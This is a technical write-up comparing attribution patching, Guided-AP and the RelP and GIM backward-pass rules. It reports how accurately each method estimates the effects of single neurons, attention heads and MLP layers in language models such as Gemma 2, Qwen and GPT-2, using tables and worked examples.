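The researchers tested this on all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They don't say whether they used values before or after the nonlinearity. The table compares methods on 30 groups of prompts per task. The error is the sum of absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of absolute true effects. Times are in seconds per layer.

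| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual error | Factual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Verify the top-ranked neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| Verify, ranked with GradDrop | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
| One HVP step on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five HVP steps on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| One-unit IG, 8 points, on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147.1 | 1.76% | 146.6 |
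| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Patch all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five HVP steps, or with eight-point IG, took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. The comparison depends partly on the implementation. In a separate measurement on attention heads, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches, but the patches ran in batches of 16 and the HVPs ran one at a time. Even so, there seems to be little reason to use these methods one neuron at a time.

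In the main experiment, with 100 prompt groups per task, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than verification alone achieved in the same running time. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The correction needs a random sample of neurons. With the median error taken from 256 top-ranked neurons instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings, because the errors of highly ranked neurons aren't typical of the rest.

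Some of the improvement depends on numerical precision. When the researchers recomputed the true effects with a more precise final step but kept the same estimates, the gains on Gemma fell to 10–23%. Refitting the correction to the more precise measurements raised them to 16–25%. Rounding in that final step therefore doesn't fully explain the shared error, but neither check ran the whole model at higher precision.

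The correction is more useful for accurately estimating thousands of small effects than for finding the most important neurons. AtP's total error was already below 2%, and both Guided-AP and verification found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Adding the same number to every unpatched neuron also can't change their order by signed effect. To get the error below 1% on IOI in Gemma, verification alone needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer, compared with 2.1 seconds for Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, verifying just 32 neurons was enough and was faster than Guided-AP. On factual prompts, Guided-AP didn't get the error below 1%.

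A second version learns each unit's typical error from earlier prompts, but the researchers tested it only on attention heads. It reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where AtP gave it a large estimate. A version for MLP neurons would have the same problem unless it included some randomly chosen measurements.

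## Can changed backward rules correct the estimate?

Integrated gradients and second-order terms take extra passes through the model. Relevance patching (RelP) instead changes how AtP's single backward pass treats nonlinear operations, so it takes no more compute than AtP. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) reports large improvements for whole MLP outputs. There is reason to think the same changes worsen the estimates for single neurons.

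### The rules

RelP has the same form as AtP, but a propagation coefficient ρ takes the place of the gradient:

effect(v) ≈ RelP(v) = (v′ − v) · ρ

The rules for computing ρ come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that divide a network's output among its inputs. Most of these methods are designed to keep the total the same from layer to layer. To apply the rules without changing the forward pass, a researcher writes each nonlinear operation as a product, marks one factor as a constant and runs ordinary backpropagation.

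| Operation | What it computes | Constant in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by a factor that depends on x | The divisor |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | Φ(z) |
| SiLU | z · σ(z) | σ(z) |
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens | The attention weights |
| Gated product | φ(z) · u | Nothing, but the gradient is halved |

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the logistic function, both of which rise from 0 to 1. Linear maps keep their ordinary gradient in these experiments.

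Papers use different subsets of these rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule, and they needed the gated rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma 2, since GPT-2 and Pythia have plain MLPs. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at about the same time, did also freeze the attention weights.

### Why halve the gradient of a gated product?

Take a gated neuron with a single number x as its input, where z = 2x and u = 3x. With SiLU as the nonlinearity, its activation is

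a = σ(z) · z · u = σ(2x) · 6x²

At x = 1, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. If we hold σ at 0.88, the derivative is 0.88 × 12x = 10.57. Multiplying this by x gives 10.57, which is twice the activation. The input reaches the product through both z and u, and this calculation counts the whole product once for each. Halving the result gives 5.28, which matches the activation.

Arora and colleagues prove that, for an entire gated MLP with σ frozen, the input times the gradient equals twice the output. This holds for any function whose output quadruples when its input doubles, as the MLP's does. Without halving the gradient at each MLP, a path through three gated MLPs would count eight times.

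The proof compares the current input with zero, but patching usually inserts a value from another prompt. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, the activation rises by 1.25. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 1.18, while the frozen and halved gradient predicts 0.53. So the rule gives the correct total when the whole input is set to zero, but less than half of the effect of this small change.

### One GELU neuron

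The frozen factor in GELU has a similar limitation. This factor, Φ(z) = GELU(z)/z, is the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's current point on the GELU curve. It therefore gives the exact change in the neuron's output if a patch moves z to 0, but generally not if the patch moves z to another value.

For the neuron whose pre-activation moves from −3 to 2, the true change is +1.96, but the ordinary gradient estimates −0.06. The frozen factor is Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00135, so the estimate becomes 5 × 0.00135 ≈ +0.007. Freezing the factor corrects the sign but doesn't fix saturation, so the estimate is still almost 300 times too small.

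A different rule uses the slope between the neuron's values on the two prompts:

slope = (φ(z′) − φ(z)) / (z′ − z)

For this neuron, the slope is 1.96 / 5 ≈ 0.39, so the estimate is exact by construction. DeepLIFT, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues mention as a related method, uses differences of this kind. The rule needs no extra passes because AtP already runs both prompts.

The difficulty is that patching one unit rarely moves a later neuron all the way to its value on the other prompt. The table compares the rules across moves of different sizes.

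| Movement of z | True change | Ordinary gradient | Frozen Φ(z) | Slope between −3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 2 | +1.96 | −0.06 | +0.007 | +1.96 |
| −3 to −2.9 | −0.0014 | −0.0012 | +0.0001 | +0.039 |
| 2 to −3 | −1.96 | −5.43 | −4.89 | −1.96 |
| 2 to 1.9 | −0.109 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.039 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 | −0.78 |

The best rule depends on the patched unit. If the unit is a post-activation neuron, its own nonlinearity doesn't matter, and these rules apply only to neurons in later layers. Patching one neuron moves most later neurons only slightly, so the ordinary gradient should work best. Patching the residual stream at every position moves every later neuron to its value on the other prompt, so the slope between the neuron's two values suits this case.

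### Correlations with patching in eight models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared AtP and RelP with real patches on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names and keeps everything else the same. The score was the difference between the two names' logits. They patched residual streams, attention outputs and MLP outputs, then computed the Pearson correlation between the estimated and measured effects.

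| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
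| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP did better than AtP for MLP outputs in every model, often by a very large margin. For attention outputs, AtP was usually good already. RelP added little except in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B, and it did slightly worse in GPT-2 small.

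RelP's results are weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Its estimates have a correlation of 0.622 with the measured effects of the model's MLP outputs, so they account for about 39% of the variance in those effects. One model isn't enough to show that size is the cause, but the near-perfect results from GPT-2 may not carry over to larger models.

### What the correlations leave out

A few large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose a model has 12 MLP layers, and patching the first changes the score by +2. Six of the others have effects of +0.1 and five have effects of −0.1. A method that is exact for those eleven layers but gives 0 for the first has a correlation of 0.14 with the true effects, while one that is exact for the first layer but reverses the sign of all the others has a correlation of 0.94.

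Something like this probably happened in GPT-2. In Nanda's IOI test, the first MLP of GPT-2 small was the only one where AtP failed. Swapping the names changes the tokens that this layer re-encodes, so its effects should be large. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that RelP's estimates are visibly closer than AtP's to the measured effects at this layer. The rise from 0.195 to 0.992 could therefore come mostly from this one layer.

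Correlations are also unaffected by scale. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1, but a circuit built with a fixed cut-off could leave out many units that belong in it. Each estimate in this experiment is a sum over all coordinates of an output vector, so the results don't show how well RelP estimates the effect of a single neuron.

### Where do the improvements come from?

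In GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP differs from AtP only in the normalisation and GELU rules. The normalisation rule is an obvious candidate for explaining why their estimates differ. Kramár and colleagues argued that freezing the normalisation divisor should help when a patch changes the residual stream's direction without changing its length much. Replacing the first MLP's output could have this effect.

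But Baroni and colleagues, also using IOI, found that removing the normalisation nonlinearity from GPT-2 small did not clearly reduce AtP's error for residual stream patches. RelP raised the correlation for such patches in the same model from 0.753 to 0.968. Both results can be true, because the studies used different measures and Baroni and colleagues had to retrain the model. Still, they suggest that the GELU rule accounts for some of RelP's improvement.

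GELU's slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13, but Φ(z) always lies between 0 and 1, so the frozen factor can't reverse or amplify a signal passing through a neuron. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so reducing many small errors might matter more than estimating any one neuron correctly. This is a guess. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report results only for the full set of rules, but removing one rule at a time would be a simple way to test it.

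They suggest that gradients become noisy in large, deep networks, but the results for MLP outputs don't show a clear trend with depth. AtP's correlation is 0.195 in GPT-2 small (12 layers), 0.551 in Medium (24 layers), 0.006 in Large (36 layers) and 0.910 in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers).

### Better layer estimates, worse neuron estimates?

RelP leaves the MLP's last linear map unchanged, so its neuron estimates add up to its layer estimate, just as AtP's do. If RelP's layer estimate is correct, the errors in its neuron estimates must add up to the total effect of interactions between neurons.

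For example, suppose 100 neurons each add 0.02 to a number s, so s = 2, and the score is ½s². The score is like a later gated neuron whose two factors both equal s. A patch sets either one contribution or all 100 to 0.

| Patch | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Halved gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 neurons | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| One neuron | −0.0398 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Halving makes the layer's estimate exact and every neuron's estimate about 50% too small.

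Pythia-410M may be a real example of this conflict. AtP did poorly on the model's whole MLP outputs, with a correlation of 0.501, but Zhang and Wang measured a median error of only 4.3% for its post-activation neurons. The prompts differed, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but we still expect RelP to be less accurate than AtP for many of this model's neurons.

The two studies that measured exact neuron effects don't establish whether changed backward rules correct the estimate. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their main comparison because it works at a different granularity, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* doesn't use it as a baseline. Adding RelP to the second study would need only one more backward pass per prompt, since the exact neuron effects are already available.

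### Good circuits from inaccurate effects

RelP could be wrong about single neurons and still find good circuits. Suppose that units p, q and r are each 1 when intact and 0 when patched, and that the score is

min(p + q, 1) + 0.2r

The intact score is 1.2. Patching p or q alone does not change the score, because each can replace the other, while patching r changes it by −0.2. If a circuit may contain only one unit, a method that uses exact effects would select r, and the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 0.17. A method that wrongly gives p and q effects of −½ each would select one of them and reach a faithfulness of 1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83.

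*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* also warns that accurate estimates of single-unit effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit when many units are patched together. The two often improve together, though. Zhang and Wang report that their second-order correction also improved circuit faithfulness.

Halving could help in a similar way when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The earlier neuron has a direct effect of −1.00 and an indirect effect of +0.90, for a total of −0.10. If the indirect effect passes through one gated MLP and RelP halves it, the estimate becomes −0.55. That is a poor estimate of the total, but the neuron would be harder to miss.

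### GIM and redundant attention

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method designed for locating circuits that makes three changes to the backward pass. GIM freezes the normalisation divisor, normalises the gradients and changes the attention softmax's temperature, which controls how evenly attention is spread.

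The temperature change addresses a form of redundancy that the paper calls attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two earlier tokens that carry the same information. Lowering the attention score of one token shifts attention to the other, so the head's output stays the same. The gradient with respect to each score is therefore zero, although lowering both would remove the information. A higher temperature in the backward pass gives other tokens some of the attention, so the gradient is no longer zero.

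For a single patch, however, zero is the correct estimate here. Correcting for redundancy should help find circuits but make estimates of single effects worse, and GIM's results seem to fit this. The GIM paper reports state-of-the-art circuit localisation, but when Zhang and Wang tested GIM on the effects of single attention heads, it was significantly worse than plain AtP on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error for the five most important heads rose from 18.1% with AtP to 54.7% with GIM. On factual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the true top five heads identified fell from 46.2% to 24.4%.

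The exception was greater-than in GPT-2 small, where GIM reduced the error from 44.1% to 41.4% but identified the top heads less well. In a smaller test on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM also cut the error, from 4.4% to 2.6% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 31.4% for pre-activation neurons. That test seems to measure the error for a typical unit rather than for the top five, so GIM may help with most units while distorting the most important ones.

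### RelP on circuit tests

Most of the evidence for RelP on small units comes from circuits. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from IG with ten steps. RelP did somewhat better than IG for neurons (here meaning any coordinate) and for feature circuits without the attention and MLP error terms. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP improved circuits of neurons but not of residual-stream SAE features.

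Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They inserted its rules into the benchmark's two best gradient methods and scored the circuits by

average of |1 − faithfulness(C_k)| over circuit sizes k

where C_k contains a fraction k of the model's connections. A lower score is better, and a faithfulness above 1 counts against a circuit as much as one below it. They reported the best RelP variant, and one of the two methods they modified takes several gradient steps, so the top result may not come from a single backward pass. RelP should do well on units as large as the benchmark's heads and MLP layers, so its ranking says little about neurons.

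Li and Subramani later used RelP on whole components and single neurons in models with gated MLPs. On the same prompt, RelP's component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with those from a version of IG. The component circuits also differed more between methods than between tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, whereas the IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

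RelP's component circuits were somewhat more specific to their tasks, with a specificity gap of 5.4 percentage points compared with 0.7 for IG. They also drew less from early layers. Halving could contribute to this, because early units have more gated MLPs after them, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't compare either method's scores with exact patches, so we can't tell which is closer to the true effects.
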